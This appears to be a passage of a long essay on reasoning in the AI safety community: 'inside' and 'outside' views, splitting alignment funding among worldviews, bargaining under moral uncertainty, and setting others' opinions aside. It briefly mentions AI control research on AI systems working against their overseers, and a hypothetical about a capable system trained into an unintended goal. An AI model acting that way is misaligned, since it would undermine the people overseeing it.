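The same commenter defended the broad sense of "outside view" by defining it as reasoning from statistics or reference classes without a causal model. Even distrusting a claim because it is strange fits this definition. If a stranger hands you a flyer claiming that the government can treat cancer with entangled particles but politicians are hoarding them, you can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because strange claims on flyers are nearly always false. This reasoning is sound for flyers because most people have seen plenty of silly ones, but strange claims about AI have no such familiar record. The commenter also conceded that the forecasters in Tetlock's studies had probably almost never reasoned this way. So the definition may describe the list well, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's charge about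 borrowed credibility.

Another reviewer liked the post but kept using both terms. In this reviewer's view, the methods on the outside list rely on patterns and the general shape of things, while those on the inside list rely on mechanisms and specific claims about how something works. The reviewer finds that the distinction helps show what an argument is meant to do, but doesn't take it to mean that one kind of reasoning is better, that science has vindicated the outside kind, or that each question has a single correct outside view.

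This difference is real and sorts most of the items correctly. It doesn't fit deference to a few trusted people, which is on the inside list but requires no knowledge of any mechanism, or combining several methods, which can involve both patterns and mechanisms. The words "pattern" and "mechanism" would also express the distinction more clearly to a newcomer, without suggesting that either has been tested.

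### Is an inside view one's "real reason"?

Kokotajlo soon came across a use that was missing from his lists. In a research proposal, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had called one of his reasons for the work his "inside view". Kokotajlo questioned him about the proposal in August 2021 and said that people in the community often talked this way, but that it had little to do with what psychologists had meant by the term. He suggested "real reason" instead.

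Hubinger replied that he had understood an inside view to be any method other than reference class forecasting, and that he didn't use the term "outside view" at all. He also didn't mean "inside view" as a synonym for "real reason", though in this case his real reason happened to be his inside view.

Hubinger's distinction is fair, because a person's real reason for doing something is whatever moved them to do it, wherever the underlying belief came from, and that can be deference. If Bob, the newcomer in Shah's example, works on robustness only because Alice recommended it, her recommendation is his real reason, and he has no model of his own.

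Kokotajlo worried about what readers would infer from the terms. Psychologists have shown that people who plan from the details of a project tend to be overoptimistic, but those experiments don't show that Hubinger's inside-view reason was less trustworthy than the more general ones he also listed. Kokotajlo wondered whether Hubinger was also signalling that the reason was controversial and that he wasn't going to argue for it there. If so, Kokotajlo hadn't understood that from the term. He would accept the terms if enough people kept using them after reading his post, but he wished the community had invented new ones.

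### Has usage changed?

People certainly didn't abandon "inside view", which Nanda and Shah were both still using in 2022.

The term "outside view" may have become rarer. In an April 2025 LessWrong discussion of research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one user wrote that the outside view implied interest rates would already be very high if AGI were coming in 2030. Another objected that the standard on the site was to taboo those words and explain the evidence. The first user found this ironic, because they had seen the term practically nowhere but LessWrong. They thought it had become less common over the past year or two, however, and linked to Kokotajlo's post as the likely cause. The post was almost four years old by then, so it is an odd explanation for such a recent decline.

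The exchange does show how the advice can help. The argument about interest rates was an appeal to defer to investors. The critic treated it as one, replying that the institutions with enough money to move prices were mostly not thinking about AGI, so their inaction was little evidence about when it would arrive. The two of them could investigate whether that is true, whereas they could have argued about "the outside view" indefinitely.

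LessWrong writers were still linking to the post years later, in the AI Futures Project's account of its new model at the end of 2025 and in the June 2026 post against asking people for their p(doom). These links show that people remember the advice, but not that they follow it. Someone could check by taking a random sample of forum comments containing "outside view" from before and after June 2021 and sorting them by Kokotajlo's list. The earlier comments would also test his guess that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

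Saying "*an* outside view" instead of "*the* outside view" is a smaller change that might remove some of the confusion. Michael Aird had suggested it, and the EA Forum commenter would have been happy with it. The new wording makes it clearer that there may be several reference classes to choose from, but people still can't tell from it whether the speaker is using a reference class at all.

### The term Kokotajlo kept

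Kokotajlo recommends "independent impression" as one of the replacements for "inside view" and "outside view", and defines it as what your view would be if you weren't deferring to anyone. His objection therefore applies to the contrast between inside and outside views, not to the one between independent impressions and all-things-considered credences. Calling an impression independent doesn't imply that the method behind it is reliable.

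He also recommends the phrase "it seems to me" for a view that you haven't adjusted for your own biases or other people's opinions. Suppose it seems to a researcher that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. She knows that she gets carried away by impressive demonstrations, so her independent impression is 40%. Several people she respects think this is much less likely, so her all-things-considered credence is 25%. The three numbers correspond closely to the model, private signal and belief in the scheme suggested for MIRI.

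People could stretch these terms too, as Lifland did with "all things considered".

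## The case for dividing resources among worldviews

If a funder has enough money and can't decide between two views of AI risk, she can give each view its own budget and let people who accept that view spend it. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, recommended this to large funders.

Holden Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, moral values or how to reason under uncertainty, and people often can't separate these. His main example compared malaria prevention with campaigns against cages for hens. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's estimates for the campaigns implied a cost of about one cent per year of hen life. The campaigns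 therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't matter at all.

Karnofsky saw that this could be an argument against splitting the money. The value of a hen's life is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two causes do about equal good, so one of them is probably far better. A funder who cares only about the expected amount of good should then give everything to the cause she expects to do more. A foundation also lacks one of investors' reasons to diversify, because backing the wrong cause won't bankrupt it.

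### Why split a budget?

Karnofsky's reply depends on the funder finding several worldviews highly plausible and facing strongly diminishing returns within each. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Let X be the good done by spending a tenth of the budget on one of the nine weaker worldviews. An even split then achieves 5X + 9X = 14X. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview does only twice as much good as spending a tenth on it, or 2 × 5X = 10X. At that rate of return, concentrating beats an even split only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

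Mistaken estimates of the worldviews' value can increase the advantage of spreading resources evenly over concentrating them. In another of Karnofsky's cases, one unknown worldview out of the ten is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. An even spread always includes the 1,000X worldview and has an expected value of about 1,011X, while concentrating on the apparent best has an expected value of only 208X. But if returns didn't diminish, concentrating would have an expected value of 1,040X, slightly more than spreading. Uncertainty about which worldview is best therefore doesn't justify a split unless returns also diminish.

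He also gave a reason based on fairness. If ten people with different values had to agree on how to use their money before learning which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever got the fortune would share it among all their causes. By Karnofsky's rule of thumb, the rich person could give up nine tenths of the money and still do half as much good by her own standards as she could have done with all of it, while the other nine would gain a great deal.

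The remaining reasons are practical. A funder with staff in several fields can change direction quickly if her views change, and can advise donors who don't share her best guess. She also makes more separate bets, so she has a better chance of learning from the results whether her judgment is good.

### Two worldviews and three projects

Most of these considerations also apply within alignment. Suppose a funder with $10 million is 60% confident that safety methods tested on current AI systems will carry over to far more capable ones, and 40% confident that they will fail. She can fund monitoring tools, mathematical theory or the training of new researchers. The table shows how much each $1 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in invented units.

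| Project | If present methods carry over | If they fail | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitoring tools | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Mathematical theory | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Training researchers | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If returns don't diminish, blending the two views into one calculation puts all $10 million into monitoring, for an expected 60 units. She could instead give $6 million to a manager who believes that present methods will carry over, and $4 million to one who believes they will fail. Each would fund the project that looks best to them, and the expected value would be

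0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52.

The split yields eight fewer units on average, but it gives her 40 units instead of nothing if present methods fail. A funder who cares only about expected value wouldn't choose the split.

Her uncertainty about the 60% doesn't favor the split either. If the right figure is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the average is still 60% and monitoring alone still does better. The split does better only if the right figure is below 50%. At 40%, for example, it would give 48 units, against 40 for monitoring alone. She might suspect that her 60% is too high if she had spent most of her time with researchers who build monitoring tools, but she should then lower her credence and redo the calculation.

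Now suppose that each project can use only $4 million well, and that each further dollar does a fifth as much good. Putting everything into monitoring gives just 31.2 units. Under the blended calculation, the best split is $4 million for monitoring, $4 million for training and $2 million for theory, which gives 52 units. The two managers do almost as well, with a total of 50. The first spends $4 million on monitoring and $2 million on training, since more money for monitoring would do little, and the second spends $4 million on theory.

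Here diminishing returns alone justify funding several projects, and separate budgets are slightly worse than a good blended calculation. Separate budgets might still be worth having because each manager can plan without estimating what the other's projects would achieve. A stronger case for them requires a reason to distrust the blended calculation.

### When there is no common unit

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has published a new explanation of its approach, *Worldview Diversification*. It argues for dividing resources mainly on the grounds that worldviews can be *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no obvious shared scale for comparing what they value. It treats diminishing returns as a supporting reason.

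A shared scale is hard to find because the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a person matters as much as 100 hens or as much as a million. If she measures everything in human lives, a hen is worth either 1/100 or 1/1,000,000 of a person, which averages about 1/200, so one person counts for about 200 hens. If she measures everything in hens, a person is worth either 100 or 1,000,000 hens, which averages 500,050. Her credences are the same in both calculations, but the first favours hens far more than the second. Open Philanthropy described this problem in a 2018 update. It found the human scale more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between the two.

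This reason is weaker in alignment. Researchers who disagree about whether present methods will carry over mostly want the same outcome, and they could state their expected progress as a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Their dispute is about facts, which credences are well suited to represent.

The 2018 update also raised a problem of method that does apply to alignment research. Some people distrust explicit calculations based on speculative estimates. A funder who includes that distrust as a probability in such a calculation has already decided against them by using the method they distrust. One alignment researcher may distrust abstract arguments about systems nobody has built, while another distrusts experiments on systems that differ from the ones that matter. To blend their views into one estimate, a funder must first decide how much to trust each kind of evidence, which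 is much of what the researchers disagree about.

### Setting the shares

In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The main worldviews were a long-termist one, which gives very high value to the distant future, and two focused on nearer benefits, one counting only humans and the other including animals. Staff would consider how credible each worldview was, how much would be at stake if it were right, and what deals its supporters might make with supporters of the others. The organisation thought staff might each write down their preferred shares and then discuss their differences, but the funders would make the final decision.

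Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all capital for long-termist work. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which helps people in need without relying on speculative arguments. Karnofsky worried that without this giving, people like him would distrust the organisation's motives, and other board members worried about deceiving themselves. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year, partly to build expertise that every worldview could use.

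Within a bucket, Open Philanthropy would make a grant if it would do more good than the last dollar the bucket would otherwise spend, so an AI grant would not have to beat a malaria grant. Specialists would choose most individual grants and have fairly stable budgets so that they could plan.

Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each one overall, but does not claim to use a precise formula. It accepts that it will therefore fail to do the most good by any single standard. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025.

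### Alignment grants

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave figures for technical AI safety, security and efforts to build the field. The organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Recent grants included:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research
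- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their overseers
- an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

These grants suit different assumptions. Control research is most valuable if people will have to rely on systems they can't trust but can still contain. An institute for mathematicians makes more sense if the problem needs ideas that present researchers lack and there is time to develop them. But a single blended estimate could justify all three, as the worked example showed, and the organisation doesn't say in the statement that it divides its alignment budget by worldview.

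Planning separately for different AI arrival dates is close to dividing resources among worldviews. In 2025, Claire Zabel launched a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams at her organisation are organised by theme and hedge across possible dates. Zabel's team can plan for early arrival without first persuading colleagues that it is likely, and a separate budget for each worldview offers much the same advantage.

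In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk over the next decade or so. Coefficient Giving now plans to spend more than ten times that and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The field has grown, partly through Coefficient Giving's grants, so returns now fall sharply at a higher level of spending.

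The main resource to divide may now be staff time rather than money. The September statement describes staff time as the main limit on the organisation's impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warns that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. A research programme that no grantmaker understands could therefore go without money even if everyone agreed that its worldview deserved a share.

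### Do the shares bring the credences back?

A funder who divides money among worldviews by credibility still has to decide how credible each one is, but she doesn't have to convert their values into a common unit. This helps when she is weighing benefits to hens against benefits to humans, because the conversion is what makes that comparison difficult. When she is choosing among alignment programmes that already share a unit, she needs nearly the same credences as someone who blends the worldviews.

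Giving each worldview an equal share would avoid the need for credences, but the result would depend on how one counts worldviews. If there were two, someone could raise mathematical theory's share from a half to two thirds by counting it as two schools. Shares based on credence avoid this problem, since a worldview with 40% credence would split into two with 20% each. Open Philanthropy faced the question of how to count worldviews in 2018, when it treated two long-termist views as almost one because they recommended much the same grants, although they differed on animals. Scientific research had its own allocation at the time for practical reasons, and it now belongs to one of the four worldviews.

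Somebody also has to decide which worldviews get nothing. Coefficient Giving divides money among those it finds plausible, so its judgment limits how diverse the funded worldviews can be. In alignment, the staff might overlook an approach because none of them had taken it seriously, and adjusting how much money each funded worldview gets would not correct that.

### Trades that everyone would accept

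Separate budgets can also waste money by every worldview's standard. In the example without diminishing returns, training researchers might be worth 7 units per $1 million on either view. Each manager would still fund a favourite project they value at 10, so the funder would get 60 units if present methods carry over and 40 if they fail. If both managers funded training instead, she would get 70 either way. Each would be tempted to break an agreement to do this, because each would expect an even better result if only the other funded training. A funder using the blended calculation would choose training without needing an agreement, because 7 is more than the expected 6 from monitoring.

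Dividing resources can also cause waste over time. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year. The grants she makes and rejects imply limits on how much she values one cause relative to another. In his example, she prefers 10 units of "green" good to 2 of "red", but 3 of red to 5 of green, so she must value a green unit at between 0.2 and 0.6 red ones. In a year with different opportunities, the same budgets can imply a range that doesn't overlap with this one.

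She could then get more of both monitoring and theory. Suppose an extra $1 million would produce either 6 units of monitoring or 2 of theory this year, and either 2 units of monitoring or 6 of theory next year. If the theory manager lends the monitoring manager $1 million now and gets it back next year, each gains 6 units and loses 2 of their own kind of work, so both come out ahead without anyone having to compare a unit of monitoring with a unit of theory.

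Sempere took Open Philanthropy's decision to abandon a single benchmark as a sign that it had this problem. But the buckets Open Philanthropy described held capital, not just a yearly allowance. A manager who can save in a poor year and spend more in a good one can make the same gain alone, as long as the bucket doesn't run out of money. The loss comes from fixing the yearly budgets. Open Philanthropy did want those to be fairly stable, so it probably accepted some of the loss so that staff could plan.

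It had also proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle, under which a funder gives up a modest, ordinary amount of good according to one worldview to do a huge and unusual amount according to another. Its example was a chance to improve two million years of human life for $1 million. That opportunity would be about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, but less than half as cost-effective as the hen campaigns on a blended estimate. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway. Sempere found the principle inelegant and would rather estimate the relative values of causes directly, then move money until the last dollar does equal good in each. He conceded that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes.

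Emily Oehlsen wrote on behalf of Open Philanthropy that it was unsure whether to equalise the returns on the last dollar spent on farm animals and on global health, or to continue with worldview diversification.

### Bargaining inside one mind

Some philosophers have proposed more systematic ways to find such trades. In the parliamentary model suggested by Nick Bostrom and others, moral theories are like delegates to a parliament, and the decision depends on what they would agree to. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) made the idea precise with a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

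In Nash's solution, the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. One can weight the parties by using credences as exponents. If a fraction *x* of the money goes to monitoring and the rest to theory, and without an agreement neither gets anything, the rule is to maximise

*x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4.

The maximum is at *x* = 0.6, so the rule leads to the same 60/40 split as before. The rule doesn't need a common unit, because if the monitoring manager counted every gain in units a tenth the size, the products for all options would rise by the same factor, leaving their order unchanged.

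The rule also selects the compromise of funding training. Separate budgets give gains of 60 and 40, for a score of 60^0.6 × 40^0.4, or about 51. Funding training gives a gain of 70 on both views, for a score of 70^0.6 × 70^0.4, or 70. Likewise, the managers in Sempere's case will agree to the loan if they bargain over both years together, but will miss it if they bargain over each year separately.

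Bargaining differs most from maximising expected value when an unlikely worldview implies enormous stakes. Suppose the funder has only 1% credence that theory will help, but on that view $1 million does 1,000 units of good. The expected value of spending $1 million on theory is then 10 units, slightly more than the 9.9 from monitoring at 99% credence. Without diminishing returns, maximising expected value gives theory the whole $10 million, while the bargaining model gives it $100,000. An earlier version of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* counted this resistance to extreme claims as an advantage but still tentatively preferred maximising expected value. In the published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered it an open question whether bargaining was better than one particular form of that approach.

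Other proposals set the shares first. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a bargain between representatives who each receive part of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in their theory. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who might divide her earnings 60/40 between global health charities and charities focused on the future. This approach is easy to apply, but it assumes that credence in a theory entitles its representative to money, which someone who maximises expected value would deny. The Nash version derives the shares through bargaining, but it must assume what happens if talks fail. If the more credible theory would then control everything, its representative has no reason to give anything up. Sempere similarly objects that a negotiated exchange rate may depend on who bargains harder.

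### Should small donors split their giving?

Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. Such a donor gives too little to run into diminishing returns, so she can give everything to whichever option is best after other funders have given. In the example with diminishing returns, the large funder put $4 million each into monitoring and training and $2 million into theory. Further money would then do 1.2 units of good per million dollars in monitoring, 1 in training and 4 in theory. A small donor with the same credences should therefore give only to theory, even though she thinks it will probably turn out to be useless.

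Some members of the effective altruism movement go further and argue that a small donor with specialised knowledge should follow her own inside view. If many such donors do this, the community still supports a range of worldviews, even though each donor follows only her own. One version of the advice is to save the money by default and give perhaps once or twice a year, to a project that the donor can argue for without deferring to anyone and is unusually well placed to judge or support. For instance, she might know from working with a researcher that he is excellent, though his lack of credentials would put off a foundation.

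Diminishing returns explain why a donor may concentrate her giving, but not why she should trust her own choice of project. She needs information that the large funders lack to justify that trust, and if she has it, her all-things-considered credence should already reflect it. A donor who has strong opinions about alignment but no such information would do better to copy someone who is well informed.

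Independent giving is also riskier when a project could do harm. If ten donors each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and any of them could fund it alone, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. People who recommend this kind of giving therefore advise donors to favour projects with little potential for damage. They also admit that donors with specialised knowledge and high incomes cluster in certain fields, including AI, so their separate choices won't produce a balanced portfolio.

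At present, small donors can offset only a little of what the largest funder does. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* describes the danger in another field, where a single philosophical or methodological mistake can spread through everything a dominant funder supports. For AI safety, *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $30 million from Macroscopic. Its expected figures for 2026 are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. Coefficient Giving's share of the four funders' total would fall from about 82% to 59%, but the range of worldviews would widen only if the other three judged alignment research differently.

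## Whether an impression can be separated from what others have said

Anyone who reports an independent impression assumes that she can tell how a question would look to her without other people's opinions. Salamon and Rayhawk had limited impressions to evidence the person had verified. Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, replied that evidence comes with "a whole range of indirection". He asked whether a fact would belong to his impression or his belief if he had just looked it up in an encyclopedia, while someone else vaguely remembered looking it up long ago. Neither person has verified the fact, and the one who vaguely remembers it may not be able to say what evidence the entry gave.

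Another commenter on *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* noted that speakers of some languages have to mark such differences. In Eastern Pomo, a Native American language of California, a verb takes one of four endings, depending on whether the speaker knows something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it or heard it from someone. English speakers could adopt a similar habit, but it wouldn't answer Hanson's question, because both people in his example got the fact from someone else.

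Aird's looser definition partly avoids the problem because it leaves out only the fact that other people hold an opinion. But it isn't obvious how someone can leave out a fact she already knows. Barnett has worked this out in more detail than the forum writers.

### Setting testimony aside

In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Ash works through a logic problem and gets the answer "yes". She then sees that Violet, who is more reliable, got "no". Ash now thinks the answer is probably "no", but when she goes over her own reasoning she still gets "yes". Barnett calls "yes" her inclination.

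Ash's inclination differs from her belief about what the core evidence supports, because that belief already includes Violet's opinion. In logic, the problem itself settles the answer. Violet is usually right, so Ash should think that the problem probably supports no.

Barnett gives a case against defining Ash's inclination as what she would believe if the core evidence were all she had. In this case, Ash looks at her teammates' answers whenever they are there, and when she is alone she gets so anxious that she comes up with nothing. With only the core evidence, she would be alone and have no answer, yet she does have an answer of her own, which is yes.

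Adding that she must reason perfectly doesn't help. A perfect reasoner would reach whatever answer the problem supports, which Ash thinks is probably Violet's.

Barnett concludes that an inclination is a judgment made with the testimony set aside. Most conditional judgments add an assumption, as in "if Harris wins Ohio, she will win the presidency", but an inclination removes evidence. On the crude view that believing something means being willing to bet on it, Ash is willing *now* to accept a bet on yes that takes effect only if she somehow loses the evidence of Violet's disagreement. Barnett admits that losing evidence is an obscure idea, and he compares Ash to a juror who must reach a verdict without considering a video because nobody obtained a search warrant for it.

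His case of Ash and Jet, who are equally good at logic, suggests a more practical test. They get different answers to a problem and both move to 50%, so they would now accept the same bets. But if Jet became convinced that Ash had only guessed, he would go back to his original answer. A researcher can ask herself what she would believe if she learned that her colleague had been guessing.

### What caused a judgment and what justifies it

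Other people's opinions can also change a person's reasoning. Barnett uses two more cases to explain when this changes her inclination.

In Barnett's first example, Tautology, Ash is asked whether a statement is a tautology. Her truth table shows that it is true in every possible case, and she remembers that "tautology" means a logical truth, so she answers yes. When Violet answers no, Ash decides that she has probably misremembered and that the word means a contradiction. From her own table and the new definition, she can now work out for herself that the answer is no. Barnett says her inclination is still yes, because her only evidence for the new definition is Violet's disagreement. If she sets the disagreement aside, she must also set aside whatever depends on it.

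In Double-checking, Violet's disagreement makes Ash go over her own work. Ash finds a mistake, corrects it and gets the answer "no". Her inclination is now "no", because the corrected reasoning justifies that answer without any reference to Violet, even though Violet caused her to look for the mistake.

This is a sensible way to decide which answer is Ash's own, but it doesn't make her errors independent of other people's. Suppose a researcher and her mentor each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. On average he will share 4 of her 20 mistakes. If she rechecks her reasoning only where they disagree, and finds every mistake she made there, she will correct the other 16. She now gets 96 questions right, and every answer rests on her own reasoning. But he shares all 4 of her remaining mistakes, so nobody could find them by comparing her answers with his.

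Ash's original definition of "tautology" presumably also came from someone else, such as a teacher. Barnett doesn't exclude it, because he uses "testimonial evidence" to mean other people's opinions on the question at issue, and the teacher had no opinion about this statement. He could hardly exclude it, since nobody can reason without words learned from others. But this means an inclination can depend heavily on what other people have said about everything except the final question.

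Barnett ends with a case where even other people's opinions on the final question seem to belong in an impression. A historian argues that a philosopher held a certain view, partly because the philosopher's contemporaries thought he did. Ignoring their opinions would be odd, because they may have discussed the view with him. Barnett agrees that the historian may count these opinions and concedes that his account needs more work. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty with colleagues inside AI companies, whose opinions may be based on systems that outsiders haven't seen.

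### Whose influence should be set aside?

Other philosophers have described similar attitudes. Alex Worsnip uses the idea of a "personal take" to address a problem in communities where some people compromise when they meet disagreement and others don't. Barnett's example of the two doctors illustrates the problem, since the doctor who compromises can lose her influence on the patient.

In *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, Skipper considers the judgments people make independently of others' influence, and asks which influences a voter should set aside. He imagines a large quiz team that votes on yes-or-no questions. If each member has a different, highly reliable adviser, the team would be foolish to ignore their advice. If all the members follow the same adviser, the team will be only as reliable as she is.

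Between these extremes, 100 voters might have 50 advisers, one for each pair of voters. Each voter alone is right 55% of the time, and each adviser 90%. The majority is right about 82% of the time if the voters ignore their advisers and more than 99.9% of the time if they follow them, even though the two voters in each pair then always vote alike. Skipper concludes that voters should set testimony aside only when the loss of independence from using it would outweigh the gain in reliability.

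By this standard, a researcher who answers a survey should worry most about opinions that she and the other respondents got from the same source. She doesn't have to remove everything she got from others. But to pick out the shared opinions, she has to know which of her opinions came from someone else, which is often hard to tell.

### A view taken apart

Like Shah, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of slides for a talk, recommends dividing a view into smaller claims. Suppose a researcher tries this with the claim that an AI system far more capable than today's will finish training with a goal its developers didn't intend. She thinks this will happen if four premises hold, and she treats the claim as false otherwise. She gives each premise a credence, assuming those above it are true.

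| Premise | Credence | How she came to accept it |
|---|---:|---|
| A very capable system will pursue goals, instead of following a large collection of habits. | 80% | Absorbed. Her mentor once explained why, and she remembers finding it convincing. |
| A system can do well in training with the wrong goal. | 95% | Checked. She trained a small simulated robot to fetch a key that always lay beside a lamp. When she moved the key, the robot still went to the lamp. |
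| Training will give the very capable system a wrong goal too. | 80% | Partly checked. She studied a published experiment on larger models but didn't rerun it. |
| The developers won't find and correct the goal before training ends. | 90% | Absorbed. Everyone in her office talks as if this were obvious. |

Multiplying the credences gives

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55.

If asked for her independent impression, she will say 55%, because she isn't aware of having adjusted that number for anyone's opinion. But by Aird's definition, her confidence in the last premise doesn't belong in an independent impression, since she has never heard a reason for that premise. The first premise is like Hanson's half-remembered fact, because she once knew a reason for it but can no longer state the reason.

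She can't delete these two premises, because her conclusion depends on them. It is also unclear what credences she should give them once she sets other people's opinions aside. Her impression would be about 7% if she gave each premise 30%, 19% if she gave each 50%, and 37% if she gave each 70%. She would do better to report that she is 76% confident (0.95 × 0.80) of the conclusion if very capable systems pursue goals and their developers don't correct them in time. A listener who disagrees with her about the two premises she absorbed from others can then use their own credences for them.

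Suppose a colleague learned from the same mentor, tested the other two premises with different experiments and arrived at 50%. If the mentor is wrong about whether capable systems pursue goals, both researchers are wrong about it too, yet anyone who heard them both would think they had reached almost the same conclusion independently.

### Concepts and standards

The table also leaves out much of what the researcher learned from her mentor. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* says that other people influence "not only what we think, but how we think". She learned from him to ask which goals a system will have. Another teacher might have taught her to ask which situations will make a system misbehave, and she might then have run different experiments. She may also have learned from him to find an explanation of the mechanism more convincing than test results, or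 the reverse.

Barnett's method doesn't work well here. Ash can set aside Violet's answer and still have a logic problem and a way to solve it, but if the researcher set aside every concept and standard she had learned from others, she would have nothing left to reason with.

Everyone forms impressions using concepts learned from others, and in many fields this does little harm. Physics students get their concepts from a few textbooks, but a student with a mistaken concept of force will make predictions that fail. Alignment researchers can test their ideas on current AI systems but not yet on far more capable ones, so a mistaken idea about those future systems could spread from one teacher to many students and last for years.

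The dependence also has advantages. The Cardiff page cites space travel and DNA sequencing as achievements that required thousands of people to build on each other's thinking. A researcher who insisted on inventing her own concepts would probably get less done and make mistakes that others had already corrected.

### Can people ignore what they have heard?

Even when a person knows exactly which opinion to set aside, she may not be able to. Psychologists have studied a similar task in the courtroom, where American judges often tell jurors to ignore evidence they should not have heard (Sklansky, 2015).

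Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence tended to shift verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. Steblay and colleagues called the remaining effect "small" but "quite robust" (quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*). When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason for them.

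How well people disregard information also depends on why they are told to disregard it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes earlier research in which mock jurors convicted less often when they heard that a wiretap was unreliable than when they heard that it was illegal. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so jurors may find it hard to see why they should ignore it. A good colleague's opinion is more like the illegal recording, because it is evidence and the researcher leaves it out of her impression only so that nobody counts it twice.

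Sandberg and her co-authors then tried to help jurors do better. Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. In most versions they also learned about an old conviction that the court should have kept from them. In the first experiment, 322 people received different combinations of four aids:

- a defence lawyer's suggestion that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak
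- an explanation that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones
- a request to commit at the start to ignoring inadmissible evidence
- a request for advice that would help future jurors ignore it.

Only the combination of all four aids had a significant effect (p = 0.03). But four aids give 15 separate effects to test, counting every combination. If none were real, the chance that at least one would still be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%.

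For the second experiment, the researchers divided 624 new participants into four groups. One group never heard about the conviction, another heard about it with no objection raised, and a third also heard the judge's instruction to ignore it. The last group received the instruction and all four aids. The instruction made no significant difference, but neither did hearing about the conviction, which multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by only 1.05. There was almost no bias for the instruction to remove, so this experiment can't show whether such instructions work.

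The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the instruction and the aids. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. People who received the aids also convicted slightly less often than those who had never heard about the conviction, so the aids may have made them more lenient without helping them ignore the conviction.

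*Can jurors ignore inadmissible evidence* notes that jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore damaging evidence that they lean towards the defendant. Similarly, a researcher anxious to seem independent might report an impression further from her colleagues' opinions than her reasoning supports.

### Repetition and anchoring

An alignment researcher may hear the same argument from five colleagues who all read it in one essay, whereas jurors usually hear inadmissible evidence only once. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports an experiment on how well people allow for such repetition. Participants rated several options after seeing information that was selectively repeated to favour one option over another. Without a warning, the repetition shifted their ratings by about 28 points on average. This is about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the shifts, although the paper's formula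 doubles it to give an effect size of d = 2.22.

Other participants heard a warning that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests. The effect was much smaller for them but did not disappear. The averages for the whole sample imply a shift of about 9 points. Warnings evidently help, but these participants had an obvious reason for distrust, which someone who hears an argument repeatedly from colleagues she respects usually lacks.

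Seeing a single number can also pull a person's estimate towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. *Ok Google* describes an experiment in which Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people how many babies are born in the United States each day, after showing them a figure that was far too low, such as 100, or far too high, such as 50,000. The estimates leaned towards whichever figure people had seen, and the replication project Many Labs 1 later found the same effect.

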